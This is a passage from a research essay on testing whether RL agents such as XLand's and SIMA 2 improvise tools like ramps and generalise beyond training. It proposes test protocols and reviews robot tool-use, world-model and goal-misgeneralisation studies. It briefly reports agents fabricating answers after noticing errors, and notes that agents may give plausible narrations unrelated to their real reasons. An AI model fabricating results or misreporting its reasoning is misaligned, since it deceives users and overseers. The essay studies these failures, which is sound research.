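averaged over the simulations. The model needed 4.2 attempts per level on average, close to the human figure, and mostly found the same levels hard. Its solution rates also matched those of 50 new players on ten further levels, without any retuning (r = 0.95). A deep Q-network, which learns by trial and error without simulating anything, did barely better than chance after training on 4,500 generated levels.

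The comparison favours simulation, but it is uneven because the researchers gave the model a physics engine, while the network had to learn how objects behave from the results of its placements. The comparison also covers only one learning algorithm, from 2015. Still, it shows that practice on thousands of related levels doesn't guarantee a skill that works in new ones.

The model's weakness matters more for ramp building. In one extra level, the easiest solution is to launch a ball over a barrier so that it hits another ball. The model solved this level only 8% of the time, because it kept knocking a different ball slightly closer to the goal. A ramp poses the same problem. Propping a slab against a ledge brings the agent no nearer to the pyramid, so a planner that judges each step by distance would assign that step no value.

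The Virtual Tools game makes luck unusually easy to measure, because a tester can try thousands of random placements in each level. If one in 20 works, at least one of five guesses will succeed about 23% of the time. But the player has no body in the scene and can't climb anything. According to *Lifelong learning of cognitive styles for physical problem-solving*, which used the game with human participants, players can't rotate a tool either, so they can't tilt a plank to make a slope. The game therefore tests whether a player can choose a useful object and where to put it. In *Reasoning decline during aging under familiar and unfamiliar physics*, people see a placement and judge only whether it will work. Asking an artificial agent the same question could show whether it fails because it predicts badly or because it searches badly.

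Xu and colleagues tested their models on a similar game, PHYRE, in which the player places a single ball. Even the most advanced models generally solved under 4% of tasks on the first attempt, and the best score after ten attempts was 23%.

### Open relatives of XLand

Stooke and colleagues describe XLand's objects as rigid bodies that players can carry and act on with gadgets, which made the ramp possible. An open copy needs at least loose objects that can lean against something, a way for the agent to move them, floors at different heights, and enough grip or a gadget to keep a ramp in place.

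*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) offers millions of ready-made tasks and runs at millions of steps per second, but its worlds are flat grids where a slab can't lean or slide. A designer could add a rule that turns a slab next to a ledge into a ramp, but the solution would then be built into the rules. XLand-MiniGrid is therefore a poor choice for testing physical improvisation, though it is a good one for testing how agents adapt over repeated attempts, as the Adaptive Agent did.

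The United Unity Universe is another open relative of XLand. Whether it suits a ramp test depends on the four requirements above, which a tester can check by building and climbing a ramp by hand before training anything. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) starts from Animal-AI and gives the agent limbs, which makes movement harder.

### A test protocol for Animal-AI

Animal-AI is the best choice for a full protocol, because the tester writes every training world and can use a simple check to exclude a structure from them. The agent can push a slab into a trench and drive across it, though it can't throw one onto a ledge. The following design is a proposal. A scripted player should first confirm that its dimensions work.

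In the probe world, a trench 4.3 units wide and 0.6 deep runs right across the arena, with food on the far side. The agent has a radius of 0.5, so it can't climb a 0.6-unit step, but a ramp leads from the trench back to the near side, so a fall only delays it. A loose slab 4 units long, 3 wide and 0.6 thick lies on the near side. If the agent pushes the slab in lengthwise, it should fill the trench except for a 0.3-unit gap, which is small enough for the agent to roll over.

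The agent starts between the slab and the trench, with the slab off to one side. If it drives straight at the food, it falls into the trench without touching the slab. To make a bridge, it has to move away from the food, get behind the slab and push.

1. **Exclude the structure.** Generate two families of training worlds. Flat worlds contain loose blocks and slabs, some of them in doorways, so the agent learns to push. Uneven worlds contain ramps, trenches and fixed bridges, but no loose blocks or boxes. Before training, a program reads every file and rejects any world that has both a movable block or box and a difference in floor height. The only rewards are food and the usual small penalty for time.
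2. **Record what happens in training.** The environment can report the agent's position at every step. In a flat world, any rise above floor level means that the agent has climbed onto something loose. Count these events and how often food followed.
3. **Train five agents from different random starting weights.** Continue until each gets the food in at least 90% of 1,000 held-out worlds from each family. If Dreamer-v3 learns too slowly, start with easier worlds. Voudouris and colleagues found that this significantly improved its results on a task with a food-releasing button.
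4. **Test with fixed weights.** Make 20 layouts with different positions for the slab, food and agent. Run each agent for 50 episodes of 1,000 steps in every layout, under each of the five conditions below.
5. **Run the baselines.** Put the random agent and the hand-written food-seeker through the same layouts. Have at least 20 adults play as well, and count only each person's first layout as a first attempt.

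| Condition | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Loose slab, no bridge | The main test |
| Fixed bridge | Whether the agent can cross a trench at all |
| Slab already in the trench | Whether it recognises a bridge that it didn't make |
| Loose slab, food on the near side | Whether it pushes slabs into trenches out of habit |
| An extra slab 2 units long | Whether it chooses an object that fits |

This comes to 25,000 episodes for the five agents, or 25 million steps, as many as Voudouris and colleagues used to train each of their own agents. The agent should sample its actions from its policy, and its starting direction should vary, because identical episodes add no information. In a billiards simulator with no randomness, Xu and colleagues saw GPT-4o-mini reach a 100% success rate by repeating one hard shot that happened to work.

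The tester should fix the definition of success before the first test. A reasonable rule is that at least four of the five agents must meet all of these conditions:

- The agent gets the food in at least 90% of episodes with a fixed bridge.
- In the main test, it crosses on the slab and gets the food at a rate at least 20 percentage points above the better of the two artificial baselines.
- It beats that baseline in at least 15 of the 20 layouts, which would happen only about 2% of the time if each layout were a coin toss.
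- It pushes the slab into the trench at least twice as often when the food is on the far side as when it is on the near side.

An agent that fails with the fixed bridge hasn't had a fair test. An agent that meets every condition except the last has used a loose object in a new way, but it may push slabs wherever it finds them. The rule excludes results with the short slab because an agent could bridge the trench deliberately and still judge length poorly.

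An agent would fail this rule if it crossed in 5% of episodes and neither baseline ever did. The tester should still report the result, because 50 successes in 1,000 episodes are very unlikely to be the kind of luck the baselines measure. The general agent in Car-Ramp started from a similar rate, and a little fine-tuning made it reliable.

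## Testing agents built on pretrained models

Checking every training file, as in the Animal-AI protocol, is much less useful if the agent starts from a model trained on a large part of the internet. Such a model has very probably processed thousands of descriptions and pictures of planks across ditches. A solution that is absent from an agent's reinforcement learning may therefore have appeared in its pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, images or video.

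The solution to the ramp test may be in a pretrained model's training data. DeepMind described the trick with the slab on a public web page in 2021, and psychology textbooks have described Köhler's chimpanzees for decades. An agent built on a recent model might pass by recalling the answer, even if it had never practised in a world with movable objects.

Tests of improvised tool use are still useful when a pretrained agent may already know the technique. Someone who props a door against a wall to climb over it is improvising, even if they already knew that planks make ramps. The agent likewise has to notice that the idea applies, pick an object that will work and put it in place, and a test can measure all of that. But success doesn't support a claim that the agent invented the technique, and a claim about what reinforcement learning contributed also needs a comparison with the pretrained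 model alone.

### SIMA 2 in unseen games

*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a DeepMind agent that plays 3D video games. The SIMA team fine-tuned Gemini Flash-Lite, a smaller version of Google's Gemini model, on recordings of people playing, with written instructions for each stretch of play. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. The agent sees the screen and acts by keyboard and mouse. It trained in ten environments, including seven commercial games, and the team then tested it in three other games and in worlds generated by Genie 3, a DeepMind model that turns text or a picture into an interactive scene.

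| Test | What the agent has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ASKA, a Viking survival game | Gather, build, craft and use menus | More than 10 points better than SIMA 1, the previous agent; first-time human players managed about 32% on 25 of the tasks |
| Minecraft | 50 kinds of fighting, mining and crafting task, with 15 starting worlds each | More than 10 points better than SIMA 1; completed tasks of 26 kinds, against two for SIMA 1; first-time players managed about 19% on 16 of the tasks |
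| The Gunk, a story game | Cross difficult ground and clear slime with a suction device | Got through the first 15 to 20 minutes while a person gave it instructions |
| Genie 3 worlds | Mostly walk to a named thing | Often succeeded, but the team gives no success rate |

The agent's count of 26 out of 50 kinds of Minecraft task is less impressive if one success in 15 runs is enough to pass a task, because an agent with a 5% chance of success in each run would pass about 54% of the time. The human figures are average success rates, so they can't be compared directly with this count. The team also warns against comparing the agent closely with people, because people more often ran out of time, while the agent more often failed through poor exploration.

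These results are good evidence that the agent can act in games it has never played, but they give little evidence of whether it can improvise tools, because the games supply tools made for the job. The suction device in The Gunk was new to the agent, but the words ABSORB and HOLD appeared on the screen, and the agent worked out from them that it should hold down the mouse button. Acting on a label is a useful skill that the 2021 XLand agent didn't have, but it is different from finding a use for a loose slab.

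SIMA 2 also practised in ASKA after the first tests. A Gemini model proposed tasks, the agent attempted them, and another Gemini model scored each recording from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. On a fixed set of tasks, the agent at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter, but by the end it scored above 50 on all of them. This shows that the agent can improve without human demonstrations, but by then ASKA was a training environment. The agent and the scorer also came from the same family of models, so a mistake they share could go unnoticed.

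### Generated worlds as a place to test

Genie 3 makes scenes on request, so SIMA 2 can't have seen the exact scene before, but this rules out only memorised layouts. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), the public announcement, describes the agent's behaviour in these worlds as "an unprecedented level of adaptability", but the tasks were ones such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop or a red mushroom in a wood. More interestingly, practice in generated cities improved the agent's scores on most of the tasks in generated countryside.

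DeepMind released a successor, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026, and Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, present it as having advanced physics. The model's product page, also titled *Genie 4* (Google DeepMind), lists worlds where agents such as SIMA can learn as a future application. It also lists limits that matter for a ramp test: the model supports about a minute of continuous interaction, and objects can change or disappear as a scene goes on. A minute is long enough for one attempt, since the XLand agent seems to have reached the pyramid in ten seconds. But if the slab gets shorter while the agent looks for the ledge, a failure would not show that the agent is unable to improvise a ramp.

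Learned simulators pose a deeper problem for this kind of test. In XLand, a physics engine determined whether a slab held the agent's weight or slid away, using fixed rules that a tester could inspect. A video model generates whatever is likely to come next, and in videos a plank leaning on a ledge usually holds. The agent might therefore get across because the scene resembles ones in which people get across, whether or not the plank would actually hold.

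In one of DeepMind's robotics demonstrations, the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a step-by-step plan, and the simulator, Genie 4, receives the steps as captions while it draws the scene. Because the captions describe what is supposed to happen, a bad plan may appear to work. A tester should give the simulator only the agent's movements and repeat any success in an ordinary physics engine.

### Choosing a substitute tool

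The clearest test of unusual physical tools uses real robots. Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning*, start with a robot that can already do a task with one tool, such as pulling a puck towards itself with a toy hockey stick. They take the stick away and offer seven other objects, including a selfie stick, a walking cane and two crowbars. The robot has to work out which will do. Their method has five steps:

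1. A vision-language model, GPT-5.2, looks at the original tool and the task and proposes features that might matter, such as the length of the shaft.
2. A 3D editor makes altered copies of the tool, for example with a shorter shaft or a flatter angle, and the simulator changes properties such as mass.
3. A simulated robot tries the task with each copy, which shows which features affect success and what range of values works.
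4. The program compares each new object with the altered copies and keeps the objects within the working range.
5. The real robot uses the chosen object, gripping it at the point that corresponds to the original handle.

The other two tasks were scooping sweets from a bowl and getting something off a high shelf. In the shelf task, a four-legged Spot robot with an arm needed a box or crate to stand on, so this task is the closest real-world counterpart to the XLand ramp. Each method gets as many guesses as there are suitable objects, and its score is the share of those guesses that are suitable. The researchers determined which objects were suitable by testing them with the real robots.

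| Method | Pulling | Scooping | Reaching the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues' method | 90% | 40% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2, shown a picture of the objects | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, also given the objects' 3D shapes | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| CoTDet, a vision model trained to spot tools | 50% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Simulating every object from a full 3D model | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The table supports the researchers' main claim that trying objects out in simulation works better than judging them by appearance. The methods that relied on appearance often ranked crowbars highly, although crowbars were too heavy for the arm. But the comparison needs a random baseline. CoTDet gives the same answer every time, so its 66.7% implies that either three or six of the eight objects in the shelf task were suitable. Picking at random would score 37.5% on average if three were suitable and 75% if six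 were, so GPT-5.2's 0% is far below chance. Perhaps it consistently preferred objects that looked suitable but weren't. The prompt also asked it for the single most relevant object, which doesn't fit well with a score based on several guesses. Newer models may do better.

None of the three tasks required a robot to discover that it needed a tool. The Spot robot was already programmed to walk forward and then reach up, and its built-in controller makes it step onto obstacles automatically. It only had to find a box of the right height and width. The test did not include picking up a box, carrying it to the shelf or realising that standing on it would help.

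*Робот сообразил использовать банан вместо щетки* (Фокин, 2026), a Russian news article, reports that a robot used a banana in place of a brush after its model had learned the action from one demonstration. This is a substitution only if the demonstration showed a brush. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, argues that one demonstration can specify a task far more precisely than words, so tests of this kind will probably become more common. Testers then have to check both the demonstration and the training data for the solution.

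### Designing a new tool

Other systems make a tool instead of finding one. In *RobotSmith* (2025), several vision-language models propose a design, the system plans how a robot should move the tool, and a simulator helps improve the shape and the movement together. The system succeeded 50.0% of the time on average, compared with 21.4% when using a general 3D shape generator and 11.1% when fetching an existing human tool. The low rate for human tools illustrates how an affordance depends on the body. A rolling pin works well for a person with two hands but is hard for a robot gripper to handle.

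*VLMgineer* (2025) has a vision-language model invent both the tool and the motion, with no worked examples in its prompt. On the researchers' own set of tasks, its designs outperformed everyday human tools by an average "normalized improvement" of 24.3%, and designs made from people's written specifications by 64.7%. These percentages are relative gains in a task score, not success rates. Penn Today's *Helping robotic arms solve problems using tools* reports that the system can also use its tools in the real world.

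Both systems show that pretrained models contain practical knowledge about shapes, and that a simulator makes this knowledge much more useful. But neither fully tests improvisation, because each system is built to design tools. An agent in a world without a ramp is not told to make anything, and it has to use the objects available, whereas a design system can choose almost any shape.

### Describing a use and carrying it out

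A model can identify what would work and still be unable to do it. The SIMA team found this gap to be much larger than the one between naming and locating tools in *ToolDex*. They gave Gemini models with no training on games the automatically scored tasks from SIMA 2's ten training environments. Despite considerable work on the prompts, Flash-Lite's success rate was 3.2% and the larger Pro model's was 7.0%. The team concluded that pretraining on language and images doesn't produce competent action in a 3D world, which needs its own training.

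That conclusion now looks too strong, at least for robot arms. *RobotUse* (2026) describes software that lets an AI agent control a robot through a set of functions and correct its movements using camera images. The agent succeeded in 54 of 120 episodes (45%), compared with 30.75% for π0.5 and 42.25% for Cosmos 3, two models built for robot control. The 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate is about 36% to 54%, so its lead over Cosmos 3 could easily be due to chance. Even equal performance would show that the interface matters a great deal, and that a low score may reflect a poor way of turning decisions into movements.

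In an experiment similar to removing the ramp, the same researchers took away the function that computes a grasp, so the agent had to find its own way to pick things up. Over 40 tasks, its successes fell from 20 to 15, while those of a rival system, CaP-X, fell from 18 to 7. In one case the agent clicked on a point in the image and brought the gripper in from 8 centimetres above the object. The experiment removed software, and picking up an object is not a new idea, but removing a familiar method and counting the remaining successes is a good design that testers could apply to physical tools.

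What an agent writes about its actions is weak evidence about why it acted. SIMA 2 produces remarks such as "That might be a campfire. I'll go check it out." It learned to do so partly from examples in which Gemini Pro added reasoning and dialogue to successful stretches of play. The added text was consistent with what was visible at the time, but it explained actions that someone had already taken. An agent trained this way could learn to write a sensible reason for an action that it chose for some other reason. If SIMA 2 wrote that it was building a ramp, a tester would still need the two-ledge world or a similar control.

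Three scores from the same probe world would separate knowing from doing:

| Condition | What the agent gets | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Describe | A picture of the world and a request for a way to reach the goal | Whether it can name the solution |
| Follow | The solution in words, to carry out | Whether it can do what it is told |
| Act | Only the goal | Whether it finds and uses the solution unaided |

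Suppose an agent names the solution in 90% of worlds, carries it out in 60% when told how, and reaches the goal in 20% when given only the goal. If naming the solution and being able to carry it out were independent, and the agent always acted on what it knew, it should succeed in about 54% of worlds. The shortfall would suggest that the agent has the knowledge but often doesn't use it. If it also succeeded in only 20% of worlds when told how, poor execution would be enough to explain the result.

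### Software tools

Two studies tested whether language models' skill with software tools carries over to new tools. In *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents*, Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller (2025) built RandomWorld, which generates functions from a list of data types. For example, it might pick "film title" as the input and "actor's name" as the output, and a language model then writes a matching name and description for the function. They trained two small models, Llama and Qwen, on 12,000 tasks that used 556 functions, then tested them on 276 tasks that used 75 other functions. Reinforcement learning raised Llama's accuracy from 48.3% to 72.1% and Qwen's from 10.9% to 53.6%. Training the models to imitate correct solutions instead gave higher accuracy, 85.5% for Llama and 71.4% for Qwen. However, the test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, and gains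 on other tests were small and mixed. On a benchmark of chained function calls, Qwen's rate of correct final answers rose from 28% to 30% and Llama's fell from 16% to 10%.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a fixed set of functions, then replaced the functions' names with random codes, changed what a function computes, and reversed the dependencies between functions. Agents trained by reinforcement learning handled new names and new rules better than agents trained by imitation, but both did badly when the dependencies were reversed, even though the documentation stated the new order. When an error made the task impossible, the agents trained by reinforcement learning often noted the error and made up an answer anyway. The researchers attribute this to rewards designed as if every task had a solution. The failure resembles that of the XLand agents that walked into a chasm after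 training in worlds without inescapable pits.

Software functions are only partly like physical tools. An agent is given a list of functions with a description of what each one does, but nothing marks a slab as a tool. Calling a function also doesn't require aim, balance or timing. These studies test whether an agent reads instructions carefully and combines steps in a new order, which an agent in a physical world also needs to do, but they don't test whether it notices that an object could be useful.

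### Altered physics, invented objects and searches of the data

A tester can't remove a pretrained model's knowledge of planks, but can build a world where that knowledge doesn't help, for example by changing the physics. Loose wood could be too slippery to climb, while foam blocks, which would normally give way, could turn rigid under a load. An agent that relies on what it learned from text will try the plank, while one that learns from the result will switch to the foam after a slip or two. In a second world that looks the same but has normal physics, the agent should choose the plank. This comparison guards against mistaking a fixed preference for foam for learning.

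This test measures only adaptation within an episode, not success at first sight, because a correct first attempt would be luck. Explaining the new rule beforehand would turn it into a test of reading, as in the software study. Failure is also hard to interpret, because wood has supported weight in nearly everything the model has learned from, and giving up that belief after one slip might be a mistake in most worlds. Strange physics also may not be new to the model, since it is common in games and fiction.

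Inventing objects avoids some of these problems. Akbulut and colleagues used an editor that can produce shapes nobody has photographed, and they generated 1,000 altered objects for one of their analyses. Such objects have no names to look up and no usual purpose. But an unfamiliar object can still have a familiar use. An agent that lays a long, flat, stiff object across a gap is using it as a plank, and has recognised a known affordance in a new shape. To go further, a tester has to give the object a property that its appearance doesn't reveal, such as sticking to one kind of floor, and let the agent discover it by handling the object. Even then, the model may have read about magnets or glue, so success with a new object doesn't establish that the idea was new.

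Searching the training data is the most direct method, but it requires access, and companies such as Google don't publish the data behind their main models. A hit proves that the solution was present, while finding nothing is weaker evidence. A search that catches 80% of relevant passages will miss a single passage a fifth of the time. If there are ten passages, the chance of missing them all is about one in ten million, provided the misses are independent. Often they aren't, because a keyword search can miss all videos, pictures and texts in languages the tester didn't think to search. The model may also have combined two facts that never appear together in one document.

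When nobody can search a model's pretraining data, testers rely on release dates to judge whether the model has seen a game before. The SIMA team chose ASKA partly because it was recent, and described it as an entirely new setting for both Gemini and the agent. But an early version of the game had been on sale since June 2024, 17 months before DeepMind announced SIMA 2, so players had time to post guides and videos. A release date can rule out prior exposure only if the game appeared after the model's data ended, and even then only for facts peculiar to that game. The team notes that ASKA requires many of the same skills as the training games, including crafting, building and tool use.

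The easiest check is to query the pretrained model before any reinforcement learning. The tester shows it pictures of the probe world and asks, in several different wordings, for ten ways to reach the goal. If one of them is the solution that the trained agent later uses, pretraining could have supplied the idea, and reinforcement learning may have added only the ability to carry it out. If the solution never appears, the model might still produce it when prompted differently, so the tester should report the wordings and the number of answers along with the result. The tester should also keep the probe world off the public internet so that later models aren't trained on it.

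## Explaining and predicting transfer beyond training

Testers can try an agent in only a few worlds, so predicting how it will behave in the rest requires an explanation of why training carries over to some new situations and not to others. XLand provides one success and one failure to compare. The agent reached the pyramid when no ramp led up to it, but it fell into the chasm in worlds where the chasm was inescapable. Each case broke a rule of the training generator, which always placed goal objects within reach at the start and never made pits that players couldn't get out of.

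### Three explanations of the ramp and the chasm

The ramp may have been a recombination of trained skills in which only the order was new. At the chasm, the agent lacked the habit of stopping at an edge, because a drop in training had never done more than waste time. This explanation is easy to fit to any result afterwards, because one can attribute every success to a new combination of skills and every failure to a missing skill. To make it testable, a tester has to list the skills and their triggers before running the test.

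Unreliable skills could explain the failures in worlds that needed several ramps, which otherwise seem to count against recombination because a second ramp takes much the same skills as the first. If the agent builds one ramp in 30% of episodes and the second is no harder, it should build both in about 9%, and it would have about a 15% chance of failing in every episode in a set of 20.

Another explanation, suggested by Stooke and colleagues, is that the agent explores by experimenting when it can't see a solution. This accounts for both results with few extra assumptions, because the ramp world allows repeated attempts and the chasm doesn't. But exploration alone doesn't explain the climb, because the agent also had to recognise a usable slope when one appeared.

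Or the agent may have learned a model of how its world works, and predicted that a slab against the ledge would act as a slope. The same model would have failed at the chasm, because every pit in training had a way out. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, researchers use "world model" for many things, and such a model needs to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. An agent could therefore predict slabs well and pits badly. Anyone who attributes a success to a world model should specify which properties the model covers.

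| Explanation | Why the ramp worked | Why the chasm didn't | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination | Familiar skills in a new order | No trained habit of stopping at an edge | Success that depends on a skill training never rewarded |
| Exploration | Failed throws are cheap | The first mistake is final | Choosing and aiming the right object from the first throw |
| World model | The agent predicts that the slab will make a slope | The agent predicts that the pit has an exit | Treating useful and useless slabs alike |

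These explanations are compatible. Exploration could have put the slab in place, for example, and a trained habit could have done the rest.

### Why uncertainty makes exploration worthwhile

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical reason why exploration helps in new worlds. Its example is a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. The robot can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time, or follow a hand-drawn map, which is always right. It can learn to read every map in its training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows.

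The map contains everything the robot needs, so in the technical sense the task is fully observed. Such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. But the robot hasn't seen enough maps to know how to read them all, which in effect hides the otters from it. Ghosh and colleagues describe its situation as an "epistemic POMDP", a partially observable MDP in which the hidden part is whatever the agent failed to learn. Many possible MDPs fit the training data D, and each has some probability P(M | D). At the start of an episode, one of them is drawn in secret, and the agent has to act without knowing which. A policy's expected reward at test time is then

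$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

where J_M(π) is the policy's expected reward in M. The best policy generally needs memory, because what happens early in an episode is evidence about which M the agent is in. Without memory, it may have to act partly at random.

One experiment demonstrated this with a game in which an agent labels pictures of clothes. The agent gets up to 20 guesses at each picture and loses a point for each wrong one. A standard algorithm learned one fixed answer for each picture, so when it was wrong it repeated the mistake. A version that tried labels in order from most to least likely did equally well in training and better on new pictures.

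Suppose the agent gives a picture a 64% chance of being a coat and a 36% chance of being a shirt. It loses 0.36 × 20 = 7.2 points on average if it keeps guessing "coat", but 0.36 if it switches after a mistake. An agent without memory does best by guessing each label in proportion to the square root of its probability. It then guesses "coat" four times in seven and loses about 0.96 points on average, ignoring the step limit.

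### A two-world example

The same reasoning applies to the ramp. In this example with invented scores, the agent sees a pyramid on a ledge and can't tell which of two worlds it is in. World A has a ramp hidden behind a block, and world B has no ramp. There is an 80% chance that the agent is in world A.

| Policy | Rewarded steps in A | Rewarded steps in B | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a ramp until time runs out | 800 | 0 | 640 |
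| Throw objects from the start | 500 | 400 | 480 |
| Search, then throw objects if there is no ramp | 800 | 350 | 710 |

Searching and then throwing is best on average. But if every training world is like A, an agent that never stops searching also scores 800, so training on these worlds doesn't favor learning to throw, and the habit has to come from somewhere else. XLand's agents could see only part of each world, and many of their goals involved moving objects, so their training already rewarded some exploration.

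The chasm is different. Suppose that dropping into a pit and climbing out on the far side earns 800 steps of reward if there is an exit and none if there isn't, while building a bridge earns 500 either way. If q is the agent's probability that the pit has no exit, dropping in is worth 800(1 − q), which beats the bridge until q exceeds 37.5%. The agent could also use 10 steps to look into the pit first, then build the bridge only if there is no exit. Looking first is worth 790(1 − q) + 490q, which beats dropping straight in once q is above 2%.

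An agent that has never encountered an inescapable pit in millions of tasks has good reason to estimate q at far below 2%. Walking into the chasm may therefore have been the best policy given its experience, and better reasoning from the same experience might not have kept it out.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy can be best in almost every possible world and still do worse on average than acting at random. If an action earns 1 point in 99% of worlds and loses 199 in the rest, always taking it loses 1 point per step on average. Choosing at random between that action and doing nothing loses only half a point. XLand's rewards can't represent this kind of danger, because an agent stuck in a pit earns 0, the same as one still looking for its goal.

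The formula assumes that the test world comes from the same prior distribution as the training data. The worlds without a ramp don't come from that distribution, because people wrote them to break the generator's rules. The theory explains why a habit of exploring could help in those worlds, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

The experimental support also comes from held-out levels rather than out-of-distribution ones. Ghosh and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of four video games from the Procgen benchmark. Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping sets of levels, penalises them for disagreeing, and combines them so as to keep any action that at least one favours. It clearly beat a standard algorithm on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. When trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, the standard agent did worse on new levels than the random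 policy it had started from, while LEEP avoided this decline. The researchers acknowledge that four policies only crudely approximate everything the agent might not know.

### Must a general agent contain a world model?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent can act intelligently by checking its surroundings instead of predicting them. An agent that throws a slab and looks at the result does something similar. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows the limits of this approach by proving that if an agent does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals with several stages, its policy must contain an approximate model of what each action does.

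The proof offers the agent choices. Suppose we want to know how often a slab stays put when the agent throws it at a ledge. The agent can meet its goal by pressing a red button and then making 100 throws in which at most k slabs stay put, or by pressing a blue button and then making 100 throws in which more than k do. A competent agent has to press the button for the more likely outcome. If slabs stay put 30% of the time, its choice should change when k is near 30, so we can vary k and estimate the probability from the agent's behaviour without looking inside the network.

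For an action a in state s, let P be the true probability that the next state is s′, and P̂ the estimate obtained this way. Then

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where n is the greatest number of stages in a goal and δ is the agent's maximum failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the estimate could be off by 22 percentage points for goals of up to 11 stages, but by only 7 for goals of up to 101 stages. Agents that care only about the next state are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about these probabilities.

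XLand's agents don't meet the theorem's assumptions:

| Assumption | Does XLand meet it? |
|---|---|
| A finite number of states and at least two actions | Yes in principle, since the simulator runs on a computer |
| The effects of actions don't change over time | Yes for the physics, but co-players with memory complicate this |
| Every state can lead to every other state | Not in the chasm worlds, and not across worlds, since one landscape never turns into another |
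| The agent sees the full state | No |
| The policy isn't random | No, the agent samples its actions |
| The agent does well on goals with several stages in a set order | XLand has no such goals |

The theorem therefore doesn't show that the XLand agent had a world model, though it may have had one. The last row matters most. An XLand goal describes a state, such as being near a pyramid, and can't specify that one thing should happen after another. Reaching the pyramid may take several steps, but an agent that can do this can't necessarily pursue any sequence of goals a tester might choose.

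*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of these assumptions. The result still holds for agents that act partly at random and see only part of the world, provided their failure rate is below 50%. A separate result for non-random policies in fully observed worlds shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough.

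Cifuentes also points out that, oddly, the extension to partial observability holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. For the goals in the proof, moving at random is optimal after the first action, so the agent only has to know which alternative is more likely. This works because the goals refer to the true state of the world; if they referred only to what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal without knowing the world at all. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking time might make the result false. XLand computes reward from the true state, as the extension requires, but it also stops after 900 steps and discounts later rewards, so the extension doesn't clearly apply to it either.

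Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem proves only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also tested agents less reliable than the theorem requires. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, these agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the formal guarantee useless. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

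This makes it more plausible that a broadly competent agent encodes how slabs behave, although XLand is far more complicated than a 20-state environment. It gives no reason to expect the agent to encode anything about inescapable pits, since the agent had never been in one.

### Assumptions that transfer along with skills

If two rules lead to the same behaviour in every training world, reward can't favour one over the other. For example, an agent might learn that all pits delay it, or only that pits with exits do. The difference matters only when the agent meets a pit without an exit.

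Goals can be ambiguous in the same way. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralisation as an agent keeping its abilities in a new situation but pursuing the wrong goal. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent does nothing sensible. The paper's best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

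A score alone could hide this failure. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions, often because it ran into the coin on its way. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

A little variety in training can make a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level learned to find them anywhere. But in a maze game where the reward was cheese, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept heading for the corner until the cheese's training positions covered quite a large area.

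In another of their games, which is closer to tool use, the agent needs keys to open chests and earns reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. An agent that collects slabs in a new world may likewise be following a habit from training, even if slabs are useful there.

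The chasm failure is different because the agent seems to have kept its goal of reaching the object on the far side, but it behaved as if it couldn't get trapped. A tester could check this by moving the object to the near side. An agent with the right goal and a false belief about pits should walk to the object and stay out of the chasm. If it still walks into the chasm, it may have learned to go somewhere other than the object.

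Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than a failure of capability, whose only risks are accidents due to incompetence. In the chasm case, the agent moves competently towards the right goal but has an accident because of a false assumption, so the case doesn't fit neatly into either category. A more capable agent could cause more damage in such an accident.

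Auditing the training generator can help predict these failures. Every rule that held throughout training is a possible assumption of the agent, so a tester can write a probe task that breaks each one. The ramp and chasm cases suggest that an agent is more likely to cope when it can discover the broken rule without much penalty and try again. Two cases are too few to establish this, especially since the explanation came after the results.

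A more convincing test would permanently remove any slab that fell into a certain trench. The agent should then do badly with one slab and much better with ten, provided that it can build a ramp.

### Why a list of trained skills isn't a limit

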